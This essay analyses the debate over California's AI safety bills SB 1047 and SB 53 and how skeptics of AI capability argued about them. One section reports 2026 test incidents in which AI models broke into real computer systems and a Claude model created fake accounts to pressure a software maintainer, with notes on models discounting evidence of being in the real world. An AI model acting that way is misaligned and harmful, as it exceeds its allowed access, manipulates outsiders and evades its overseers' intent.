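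Marcus also valued the whistleblower protections, which former OpenAI employees had convinced him were critical. The four professors who wrote to Newsom gave a similar reason, and Bengio and colleagues added that AI systems that could cause a catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops. Whistleblowers are useful to people worried about reliability because a company's staff are usually the first to know that a product doesn't work. But SB 1047 protected whistleblowers only if they reported a breach of its safety rules or an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

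Marcus said his most important reason for backing SB 1047 was political. If the bill failed, people would conclude that "Big Tech always wins", and nobody would bother to try again. This prediction was mostly wrong. Wiener introduced SB 53 a little over three months after the veto, and Newsom signed it within the year. Marcus has a better case for his warning that later efforts would suffer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved an earlier version of SB 53 by 10 votes to 0, but legislators then narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The final law contains no duty of reasonable care, the part of SB 1047 that Marcus and Ramakrishnan thought would deter companies. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the veto, since the same companies would have lobbied against a second bill anyway.

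### His complaints about the weakened bill

Marcus quoted Carissa Véliz, a philosopher who writes about the ethics of technology, on what the bill had lost. According to Véliz, the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, the bill no longer created an agency to monitor compliance, companies no longer had to certify their testing under penalty of perjury, and "reasonable care" had replaced "reasonable assurance". Her list is accurate except for the claim about lawsuits. The attorney general could still ask a court to order compliance before anyone was hurt, and could seek fines over an imminent threat to public safety.

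Marcus repeated the mistake when he wrote that the bill could "basically" be used only after something really bad had happened. But he was right about ordinary carelessness. A developer that skipped its tests without incident would have paid no fine, and a court order would have required a threat of irreparable injury.

He was also unimpressed by the new standard of reasonable care. He expected companies worth billions or trillions of dollars to "make mincemeat" of it in court, and thought cases might take years. He feared that some companies would take the risk and follow the advice of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, to let the lawyers "clean up the mess" afterwards.

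These complaints weaken Marcus's own argument for deterrence. If companies expect to beat the standard, making it better known will do little to deter them. Marcus answered that the bill could do good even if it never led to a penalty, because companies would think about their liability earlier. That might be true of a cautious company, but much less so of one that took Schmidt's advice. By the time of the veto, Marcus was claiming less for the bill. He told KQED's *California Blinks* (2024) that its value had been mainly symbolic, though he also thought Newsom had signaled to Silicon Valley that it could "cause enormous chaos" and probably never have to fix it.

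Marcus's other main complaint was that the bill was too narrow. He had told the Senate in 2023 that AI posed many risks, among them bias, defamation, invasion of privacy and lost jobs, and SB 1047 addressed almost none of them. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman, opposed the bill partly for the same reason. Wiener replied that SB 1047 was one of many AI bills before the legislature, some of which dealt with deepfakes and political advertising. Marcus accepted this but worried that legislators would pass SB 1047 and decide that AI had "been taken care of".

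Marcus ultimately wanted a comprehensive federal law, and he thought a patchwork of state laws could hold back AI development. OpenAI cited the same risk as a reason to stop SB 1047, but Marcus thought California should go first anyway.

### A medical chatbot that gives the wrong dose

A hypothetical case helps show how narrow the bill was. A company sells clinics a chatbot that recommends drug doses, built by connecting someone else's frontier model to the clinics' record systems. For some patients the chatbot recommends ten times the right dose, the nurses trust it, and six people die.

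SB 1047 would have applied only if the underlying model was large and expensive enough to be a covered model. If so, under the California Legislature's final text the chatbot would have been a "covered model derivative", because it combined the model with other software. The duties would have stayed with the original developer. The clinics would have had none, and neither would the company that sold the chatbot, unless it had also done more than $10 million worth of further training.

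The six deaths would almost certainly not have counted as a critical harm. Nobody used a weapon or attacked critical infrastructure. The clause on models acting with little human oversight required conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and six deaths spread over several clinics would probably not count as mass casualties. The deaths would also have fallen short of $500 million in damage. The bill did not assign a dollar value to a life, but if a court valued each death at $10 million, it would take 50 deaths to reach the threshold.

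Most of the bill would therefore not have applied. The developer would not have had to test for dosing errors before release, and the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm would not have covered them. It would not have had to report the deaths within 72 hours, because a reportable incident had to increase the risk of critical harm. An employee who knew about the errors and told the attorney general would have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law for protection. But SB 1047 would have given that employee an anonymous channel inside the company for reporting breaches of any law.

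It is less clear whether fines would have applied, because the main penalty could be triggered by a single death if a violation of the bill had caused it. SB 1047 required developers to follow their safety protocols as written. If a developer had promised in its protocol to test medical advice and then skipped the tests, a court might have found that breaking the promise caused the deaths. The fine for a first violation could then have reached $10 million or more. A developer that had promised nothing about medical advice would have owed nothing, so a careful lawyer would probably have advised limiting the protocol to weapons and cyberattacks.

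The patients' families could still have sued under other laws, which the bill left unchanged, but the bill would not have helped them much. The test records and published protocol would mostly have covered much larger disasters. The bill voided contract terms that waived liability, but only for violations of the bill itself.

SB 1047 might have covered the failures that reliability critics worry about, but only when the harm was enormous. If a chatbot with tens of millions of users made dosing errors and thousands of people died before anyone noticed, those deaths would be mass casualties. The bill also covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity, and this clause did not require a crime. A court might have applied it to dosing errors on that scale, in which case the developer would have had to assess before release whether its model could cause them.

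A reliability critic could still support the bill for its audits and records and for the precedent it would set. But the bill would have done very little for the six patients, and a critic who cared mainly about people like them would have needed a different law. Marcus acknowledged the bill's limits when he called it just a start.

### Whether AI can be overhyped and dangerous

Critics could call Marcus inconsistent for arguing that AI is much less capable than its makers claim while supporting a law about mass casualties. He faced a similar complaint in 2023, when he shared Geoffrey Hinton's worry that AI might wipe out humanity and people on Twitter began to speculate about what he really believed. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, Marcus replied that he had not changed his mind. He still agreed with LeCun that language models were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. His immediate worry was what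 he called mediocre AI, which is unreliable but widely used and connected to other systems.

Gary Marcus argued that power matters most, that it often comes down to access, and that a fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. He gave the example of Adept, which had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software, although the models often made things up. He also cited a report by Europol, the EU's police agency, on how criminals could use chatbots for phishing, impersonation and propaganda. He told the Taipei Times (2023) that someone might use AI to manipulate the markets, Russia might get the blame, and the dispute could escalate into nuclear war.

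This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. A fraudster needs a model that writes fluently and cheaply, whether or not it understands anything. Excessive trust is an even better example, because hype makes it worse. The nurses in the chatbot case followed a bad recommendation because they thought the system was better than it was. Someone who believes companies exaggerate what AI can do therefore has more reason to worry about this kind of accident.

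The answer fits SB 1047 less well. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* extends the argument to biological weapons and large cyberattacks, for which a model needs only the relevant expertise. But many capability skeptics doubt that language models have that expertise. Most of the frauds and fakes that worried Marcus would also have fallen far below the bill's thresholds. He thought the worst outcomes were possible but said nobody knew how likely they were, which can justify some precautions. He compared ignoring a risk because others are larger to dropping seatbelt laws because cancer kills more people.

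One reader objected in a comment on Marcus's August essay that SB 1047 was "a gift to the industry". The reader argued that a special California law for these models would certify that they were as powerful as the companies claimed, and that auditors would collect large fees for nothing. Marcus expected the opposite, that the law would make AI look like any other regulated product. The bill made few claims about existing models, and its findings were about what "future development" might make possible. But the reader had a point, because a company could still have used the law in its advertising.

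### Other critics on record

Few other prominent critics of AI's reliability publicly backed the bill. The nearest parallel to Marcus is Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns to hold large technology companies to account. It had published a report on promises about AI and elections that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others had broken, and it joined 40 other organizations in demanding safeguards against political deepfakes. SB 1047 would not have dealt with deepfakes, but the group asked Californians to call their Assembly members in support of it. In the group's *Statement on Gov. Newsom’s Veto of California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024), its director, Nicole Gill, called the veto a "massive giveaway to Big Tech companies" and said Americans were being used as guinea pigs without their consent. Like Marcus, the group cared more about making the companies answerable than about the particular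 disasters the bill was meant to prevent.

Rob Eleveld, co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, also thought lobbying had gutted the bill, but he was more pessimistic about what remained. His group wants safeguards on AI, and he linked the way companies collect training data to invented facts and privacy violations. He concluded in *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog* that the amendments might keep the bill from having any real effect on safety.

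Deborah Raji, a computer scientist known for auditing AI systems that companies had already put into use, does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 1047, although the bill required audits. House Science Committee Democrats cited a 2020 paper by Raji and Roel Dobbe in a footnote to their letter against the bill, but the footnote is not evidence that she shared their view.

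## Skeptics who opposed SB 1047 as a response to speculative risks

Gary Marcus doubted the technology but supported SB 1047, while other skeptics with similar doubts opposed it. Some thought the abilities it guarded against were a long way off. Some thought a law about catastrophes would give official support to the industry's marketing. Others complained that it ignored the harm AI was already doing. People often conflated these objections, but a critic can hold any one of them without the others. Events since 2024 have weakened the first objection the most.

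### How soon AI might become dangerous

In September 2024, Geoffrey Hinton endorsed a letter from about 120 current and former AI company employees asking Newsom to sign the bill. Yann LeCun replied on X the next day. VentureBeat quoted him as writing that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI could do in the near term. He blamed inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead and their ability to make fast progress".

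LeCun gave a reason the employees might be wrong but did not show that they were. His suspicion was fair, since people who work at a company that expects to change the world may come to expect it too. But the employees knew their companies' work from the inside, and LeCun worked for a company that was lobbying against the bill. His explanation did not fit Hinton, who had left Google the year before to speak more freely about AI's risks, or professors such as Bengio and Russell. It also did not address the employees' other claim, that companies could feasibly test for the dangers.

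LeCun also signed *Open Letter*, a petition asking Newsom for a veto. The petition did not discuss what AI could or could not do. Its main sentence, about open-source development and small businesses, matched almost word for word a sentence from Andreessen Horowitz that *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) had quoted in July. Some of the signatories added their own messages, and these disagreed about the technology, so opposition to the bill is a poor guide to what someone thought of AI's abilities. Rohan Tandon, a manager at Panther Labs, dismissed AI as "overblown marketing" and did not expect real AI within a hundred years. Rahul Sood, who runs Irreverent Labs, opposed the bill because he thought AI was "the most important emerging space on earth".

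Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who specializes in technology, made the case about distant abilities more calmly in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* He thought most people who worried about rogue AI were confusing a model's ability to sound intelligent with real intelligence. He accepted that some AI was dangerous, such as autonomous weapons, but thought it overkill to apply the same safeguards to an AI that writes poetry. He was not sure the bill's benefits were worth its costs, which he expected to fall hardest on startups and open-source developers.

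The poetry example does not fit SB 1047. Lemley described the bill as covering all AI projects, but the final text covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and some expensive modifications of them. No company spends that much to train a model only to write poetry. A model of that size that can write a sonnet can also write software, and its developer cannot know everything else it can do without testing it.

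"Rogue AI" also describes only part of what SB 1047 addressed. The bill covered models that act with little human oversight, but also people who use a model to make a weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Lemley's distinction is still useful for those cases, because someone who follows weapon-making instructions that merely sound expert will probably fail. Legislators mainly needed to know whether the models' answers were correct, and a model can give correct answers whether or not it deserves to be called intelligent.

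### Mike Knoop's change of mind

In June 2024, Mike Knoop, co-founder of the office automation company Zapier, and the Google researcher François Chollet launched the ARC Prize, which offered more than $1 million for beating a test Chollet had designed in 2019. The test consists of small puzzles that people find easy, and each is new, so a model cannot pass by memorizing answers. To win the main prize, a program had to solve 85 percent of them. The best score that summer was about 39 percent.

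Knoop took the slow progress on this test as evidence that larger language models would not lead to AGI without new ideas. In Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, he called the fear of superintelligence a "mythical story" that people had reasoned their way into without evidence. He expected AGI to arrive in small steps, giving society time to see what each system could do before making rules for it. He feared that early regulation would cut off good futures before anyone had explored them.

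Like Knoop, Scott Aaronson thought that gradual progress would give governments time to respond, but he saw this as a reason to pass SB 1047. They disagreed about what a government needs in order to respond well. Knoop wanted regulators to look at what systems can and cannot do, but regulators can only do this if somebody has tested the systems and kept the results, as SB 1047 would have required the developers of the largest models to do.

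Knoop opposed the bill at first. By late August 2024 he could accept it, because he had decided that it would do practically nothing and that passing it might reassure worried people and prevent something worse. His view of the danger had not changed, and he would still have opposed the bill if he had expected it to have any real effect. Marcus, by contrast, valued the bill because it might make at least one company more careful.

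It is unclear whether even this mild tolerance lasted. Knoop is the fifth of 228 signatories on the petition for a veto, which organizers were still updating in mid-September. The signatures are undated, so he may have signed before he softened or after he changed his mind again.

Knoop was more supportive of testing that placed no duties on developers. In March 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, asked the White House to support independent organizations that evaluate AI and to set up a federal center for benchmarks. SB 1047's auditors could have used both. One of the stronger complaints against the bill had been that nobody agreed on how to run its tests, and Knoop was now proposing a way to fix that.

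### Whether a safety law endorses the hype

The reader who replied to Marcus's August essay by calling SB 1047 "a gift to the industry" had a lower opinion of language models than Knoop did. The reader thought the models were fluent but incompetent and offered no information that people could not find elsewhere, and so considered a law certifying them as dangerous worse than useless.

Companies benefit when people believe that their models are almost powerful enough to be dangerous, because customers and investors pay for power. A state's warnings are harder to dismiss as advertising than a company's. If California required precautions against mass casualties, it would be telling the public that chatbots belong in the same category as chemical plants. The companies could complain about the cost of the precautions and still benefit from the reputation for power.

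The reader also objected that the bill's thresholds measured how much computing a developer had used and paid for, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The reader thought that limits drawn from the models of 2024 might miss a cheap but dangerous model later, or catch an expensive but harmless one. Any threshold based on cost has this weakness, but the bill's threshold decided only who had to run tests, and the tests were meant to find out what the model could do. A company whose tests found no dangerous ability would have had to keep records showing this, which would have been awkward if it was claiming greater capabilities to investors.

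Google, Meta and OpenAI also all opposed the law, though they should have welcomed it if it had been worth more to them as advertising than it cost. A company can get much the same reputation at lower cost by publishing a voluntary safety policy, which carries no audits or penalties. An SB 1047 audit would also have been a modest endorsement, because it would have established only whether a company was complying with a safety law, not whether its product worked, as drug approval does.

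Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) defended the bill's focus on weapons in August 2024 partly by noting that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified such weapons as a potential threat from their own models. A skeptic could reasonably call this circular, since the state would be relying on the companies' accounts of their own products. Wiener could also point to people who were not selling AI models. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected advanced models to be able to create new pathogens soon. An expert who had tested one model intensively reported that such tools had gone from "absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". Both were individual judgments, and Esvelt's was a forecast.

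### Present harms and the limits of one bill

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the U.S. House of Representatives, objected to SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She complained that the bill was heavily skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. Her argument did not depend on the models being weak. She wrote that there was ample evidence that discrimination and misinformation were already problems, but little that advanced models had caused mass casualties.

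Lofgren supported the bill's whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Marcus also valued the whistleblower protections, and both thought the bill neglected most of AI's harms. But Marcus wanted the legislature to pass the bill, while Lofgren wanted it set aside for further study. Marcus saw a narrow law as a first step that would make broader laws easier to pass. Lofgren thought the science of testing was too immature to support even this narrow law, and that the bill would tie companies to standards that did not yet exist.

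Wiener replied four days later. He denied that the bill was about human extinction, and said that its concerns were "severe and very tangible", such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banks. He was right about extinction, because the bill's definition of critical harm covered much smaller disasters. But Lofgren's objection to "hypothetical" risks still applied, because an AI-assisted cyberattack on the grid, though much more plausible than human extinction, was also hypothetical in August 2024.

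His answer about present harms was that legislatures work differently. Congress often combines proposals into one large package, while California's legislature usually considers them one at a time, so nobody expected SB 1047 to deal with everything. He had told Goldman the same thing more briefly in July: "You can't do everything in one bill." He told Lofgren that the session had begun with more than 50 bills related to AI and that about 30 were still alive, and he described nine. They covered, among other things:

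- sexual deepfakes, including computer-generated images of children
- deceptive election material
- digital copies of dead performers
- labels and detection tools for AI-generated content
- impact assessments for automated decision tools, which can discriminate

These nine bills dealt with three of the five harms on Lofgren's list, but not with environmental damage or job losses. Wiener did not claim otherwise, and he offered to send her a complete list of pending AI bills. He added that a number of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the other bills. The neglect of present harms therefore cannot have been those companies' real objection.

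An article in The Nation (2024) gave a sharper version of his answer, comparing Lofgren's argument to rejecting a wildfire bill because it did nothing about floods. The comparison is a good reply to the complaint that the bill neglected other problems. It is a weaker reply to the complaint about evidence, because wildfires are known to happen in California, whereas Lofgren thought the legislature was preparing for a disaster that nobody had yet shown to be likely.

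Public attention was also limited, which Wiener's list of bills could not change. A legislature can consider 30 AI bills at once, but the public cannot follow them all, and SB 1047 received far more attention than most. Lemley noted that Hollywood had joined the campaign for it, although the bill had "essentially nothing to do with things they care about", and he took this as a sign of wider frustration with generative AI. This gives some support to Lofgren's worry, because people with a present grievance had put their effort into a law that would not address it, but nobody can say whether they would otherwise have campaigned for one of the narrower bills.

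Lofgren praised Newsom for vetoing SB 1047. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she repeated that the federal government should make the rules on AI risk and base them on "empirical data." Newsom agreed with her about data, but in his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, he also agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public.

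### Prominent critics who took no recorded position

Some of the best-known critics of AI hype do not appear to have taken a public position on either SB 1047 or SB 53. They include Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington; Timnit Gebru, the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute; Alex Hanna, the institute's director of research; and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who writes about the limits of AI. Their positions can't be inferred from their general views, because other people with the same general views reached opposite conclusions about the bills.

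In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a May 2026 episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) mocked a panel on the existential threat of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders had organized. Bender said that superintelligence was "never gonna happen". Hanna was frustrated that Sanders spent most of his time on extinction after mentioning data centers and workers, where she saw actual harm. These objections resemble Lofgren's, but Hanna also complained that talk of autonomous AI draws attention away from the people who decide which critical systems to connect it to. Someone who wants to hold those people accountable might have liked SB 1047's audits and whistleblower rules, as Marcus did, or might have thought that the bill held the wrong people responsible.

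### What AI could do by late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed it with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

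This is strong evidence against LeCun's claim in September 2024 that the companies' employees were naive about the difficulty of the next steps and overestimated how fast they could move. They were much closer to the truth about speed than he was. One proof does not settle his older, separate argument that language models will never reason as people do. But the bill did not depend on whether he was right about that, since it concerned what the models could do.

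The proof is also a good test of Lemley's distinction between sounding intelligent and being intelligent. Lean rejects an argument with a gap in it, even one fluent enough that it could fool a tired reader, so in mathematics, at least, the models had gone well beyond sounding right.

Bender and Hanna had a good reason to distrust most reports of AI progress. In their May podcast, Hanna argued that scores on SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, are weak evidence of how well models do real-world work, and Bender added that the answers might have been in the training data. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), reports that OpenAI had already found similar flaws in one version of the test in February. Models had seen some of the questions in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The Riemann hypothesis avoids both problems, because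 no proof existed for a model to memorize and the checker does not reject correct proofs.

Knoop's forecast also held up poorly. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model passed his 85 percent mark on a version of the test that allowed far more computing power than the prize did. He had also told Sequoia Capital that without AGI, people would never have AI systems that could invent and discover things alongside them. By November 2026, they had such a system in Claude. Either Claude was closer to AGI than Knoop had expected a language model to get, or discovery did not require AGI. He was right, though, that progress would come in steps that people could watch.

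None of this proves that a model can help someone build a weapon. A model can check each step of a proof in seconds, but making a pathogen takes slow, difficult laboratory work, and fluent advice about that work may still be wrong. Cyberattacks provide evidence that bears more directly on the bills.

### Models that attacked real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems while their developers were testing them. Anthropic (2026) disclosed four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The testers had told the Claude models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their own models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and a report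 in the Indian Express (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July. According to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), a Claude model attacked a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

These incidents are better evidence of capability than a benchmark score, because a model can't break into a working system merely by sounding like an expert. It is no longer reasonable to doubt, as a skeptic could in 2024, that language models would soon be able to attack real targets. But the testers had asked the models to carry out attacks, and the UK institute had turned off the safeguards that normally limit them. Breaking into one company's systems is also much easier than shutting down a power grid.

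The incidents also support the reliability critics' doubts about the models' judgment. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, although it found no attempt to conceal anything in those four cases. When the UK institute replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. A model can evidently give the right answer about harm without acting on it. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much their judgment had improved.

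Marcus had expected trouble from unreliable, widely connected systems, but he did not expect them to be this capable, and the combination is worse than the mediocre AI he described. Bender's account of AI agents fits less well. On the podcast, she described them as machines that produce text, which people have connected to other software so that random actions take place in the world. The models' actions were not random, since they were working steadily on the tasks that testers had set. But Hanna's question about who connects these systems to what is worth asking about Anthropic's four cases. A person's mistake put the models on the internet, and the models then ignored the signs that this had happened.

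### How far the incidents fell short of the bills' thresholds

Nobody reported deaths from the 2026 incidents, or losses anywhere near the damage thresholds of $500 million in SB 1047 and $1 billion in SB 53. A critic who called AI catastrophes hypothetical in 2024 could still call them that at the end of 2026.

The incidents were similar in kind to the harms in the bills, though. Models that enter real systems their testers never meant them to touch come close to two of SB 53's categories, which *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarizes as autonomous crime and loss of control. Before 2026, supporters had to argue that such behavior might occur outside a simulation. Now the disagreement is about how much damage it could do and how soon, a narrower question than the one LeCun and Hinton argued about.

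The two bills would have treated these near misses differently. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report its four cases to California. The law's rule on deception covers only models that deceive their developers, so it does not apply to the UK case either, where the fake accounts deceived an outsider. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. A company could have argued that a break-in during a test did not increase that risk, but would have had to make that argument to the attorney general.

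## The objection that safety depends on how a model is used

SB 1047 put most of its duties on a model's developer, and many of them applied before anyone had used the model. Some critics argued that nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing who is using it and for what, so the law should regulate uses instead. On its face, this objection doesn't depend on doubting AI's abilities. Its best-known source is an essay by two computer scientists that does not mention the bill.

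### Phishing emails and missing context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton are known for AI Snake Oil, a newsletter and later a book about exaggerated claims for AI. In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), they argued against the assumption that a model is safe or unsafe in itself. They thought most people in the field held this assumption without stating it.

They started with phishing, in which a fraudster's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link. Such an email might mention an urgent deadline on a real project and ask the reader to click, and an honest colleague could send the same words. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. A developer could therefore stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails, which would also stop much ordinary marketing.

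They applied the same reasoning to biological weapons. The facts about making a pathogen were already on the internet, they wrote, and the hard part was the practical work of getting materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. A model might help with some of this, as it helps with most knowledge work. But most of a bioterrorist's questions would be ordinary ones about synthetic biology, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to turn away bioengineers too. Disinformation is no easier to block, because a campaign can work without false statements. They cited research on social media finding that true but misleading material increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did.

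Developers might eventually prevent jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards, but even a model with perfect safeguards would write the phishing email, because nothing in the request is wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor drew four conclusions for policy:

- Defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the points where an attacker has to act. Email scanners and lists of blocked sites catch phishing whoever wrote it.
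- If so, it may matter less than people think whether a company keeps its weights private. Researchers should measure the marginal risk of each kind of release. By that measure, the authors and their colleagues had found that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, but a substantial one in sexual images made without consent.
- Testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses, a practice called red teaming, should stop asking whether anyone can misuse it, since the answer is always yes. They should find out what the newest models let attackers do, so that defenders have early warning.
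- Outsiders should lead this testing. A developer that proved its model could hack, and had no way to prevent it, would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a hacking tool. It would do better not to find out.

They made an exception for outputs that are harmful whatever the user intends, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which they thought developers should train models to refuse to produce. They thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents. They also set aside overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they thought it made sense to study the model itself.

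Neither author appears to have published a statement on SB 1047, although Narayanan later joined other researchers in asking for stronger evidence behind AI policy. In the essay, they come closest to addressing the bill when they complain that policymakers had settled on a threshold of 10^26 operations "rather arbitrarily". SB 1047 used that number, but so did President Biden's executive order on AI. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that the order required developers to report red-teaming results for any model above the threshold.

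It is hard to guess how Narayanan and Kapoor would have judged the bill. It counted only marginal risk, brought in outside auditors, and let courts hold a developer's failure to investigate against it, which would have reduced the incentive to avoid learning about risks. But it also banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which required developers to predict what strangers would do with the model. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that anyone could usually predict this by looking at the model.

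### Andrew Ng's motor and blender

Andrew Ng, who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI and runs an investment fund for AI companies, used the essay to argue against SB 1047. After the Senate passed the bill in May 2024, he published *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter in his newsletter. In it he distinguished a technology, which people can apply to many problems, from an application, which is a specific product for specific customers. For example, an electric motor is a technology, and a blender, dialysis machine or guided bomb that contains one is an application.

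Ng imagined a law that made motor manufacturers liable whenever anyone used a motor to do harm. Manufacturers, he argued, would close or make motors too small to be useful. The law might prevent some guided bombs, but it would also prevent blenders and dialysis machines. He thought legislators should regulate blenders and ban certain munitions, but not regulate motors. "Safety is a property of applications," he wrote, crediting Narayanan and Kapoor. The day after the Assembly passed SB 1047, he repeated the argument without naming them in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024). He also praised measures against sexual deepfakes and fake product reviews as the right kind of regulation.

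Ng cited Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in a letter whose main complaint was that the bill might make developers liable, but he left out the end of the essay. There, they wrote that developers profit from the good uses of AI and so have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of the harmful ones. They called the lack of any legal means to make developers pay the great challenge of AI policy.

Ng's comparison with motors also made the bill sound harsher than it was, especially by August. Developers would not have been liable for every harmful use. Ng was right in TIME that no company can guarantee how people will use its technology, but this was no longer relevant because the amended bill required reasonable care. A motor's maker also knows fairly well what the motor can do, while it can take months of testing to find out whether a frontier model can explain how to build a bomb.

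The journalist Timothy Lee offered a better comparison in Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024). He imagined legislators in 1984 who foresaw remote-controlled bombs, hidden cameras and hacking, and required Intel to certify each new computer chip against them. The danger depends on the device and its user, so no one could find it by examining the chip. Lee thought that whether an AI model is dangerous was too vague a question to have a useful answer, and that it made more sense to ask about self-driving cars or biased hiring software.

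One of Lee's readers replied that regulating finished products would be enough if AI were only ever as dangerous as computer chips. If it might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, the reader argued, governments would want to control the ingredients, as they do with fissile material. So the argument about use depends on a view of what AI will be able to do. Ng made his view fairly clear after the veto, when he accused some of the people behind laws like SB 1047 of using "science fiction narratives" about superintelligence in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*.

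### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of 29 September, Newsom (2024) wrote that the key question was whether to regulate models by the cost and computing power that went into them or by the risks they actually posed. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether an AI system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

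Newsom's position was otherwise far from Ng's. He rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve, wanted "proactive guardrails", and thought California might have to act alone. Fortune read his veto message as a call for a future bill that dealt only with high-risk uses, though he did not quite ask for that. SB 53, which he signed a year later, sorted developers by computing power and revenue, regardless of how their models were used.

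Wiener complained in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two criticisms are compatible, since a law could cover dangerous uses of small models and leave harmless uses of large ones alone. But Newsom was wrong to say that SB 1047 applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. A company that used a covered model to sort its mail would have had no duties under the bill. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, pointed out that the bill did not restrict functions and governed only whether a model was safe to release. He overstated this a little by adding that developers had no further duties after release, because the audits and incident reports would have continued.

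Mowshowitz also doubted that Newsom meant what he wrote about small models. Earlier in September, the governor had voiced concern about the bill's "chilling effect" on open-source developers, so it was odd for him to complain that it exempted small developers. He would probably have been less likely to sign a broader bill. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether size is a good way to decide who needs oversight.

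### Whether size is a good proxy for danger

In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the best models then in use had taken about a tenth of SB 1047's computing threshold to train. It accepted that a model of that size might one day be able to cause critical harm, and that models above the threshold might prove harmless, so it proposed letting the state adjust the threshold.

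The committee saw a worse problem with fine-tuning. A developer would remain responsible for its model until someone else had trained it further using 3×10^25 operations, nearly a third of the original threshold. But OpenAI had reported that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, a tiny fraction of its original training text. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety through all the training in between. The later switch to reasonable care made the duty more manageable, but others could still change a model's behavior long before the developer's responsibility ended.

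The state could not adjust SB 1047's $100 million cost test. Opponents pointed out in the R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* that computing prices fall so fast that a competitor could train a model six months later and escape the law. The objection was fair, and SB 53 has no cost test.

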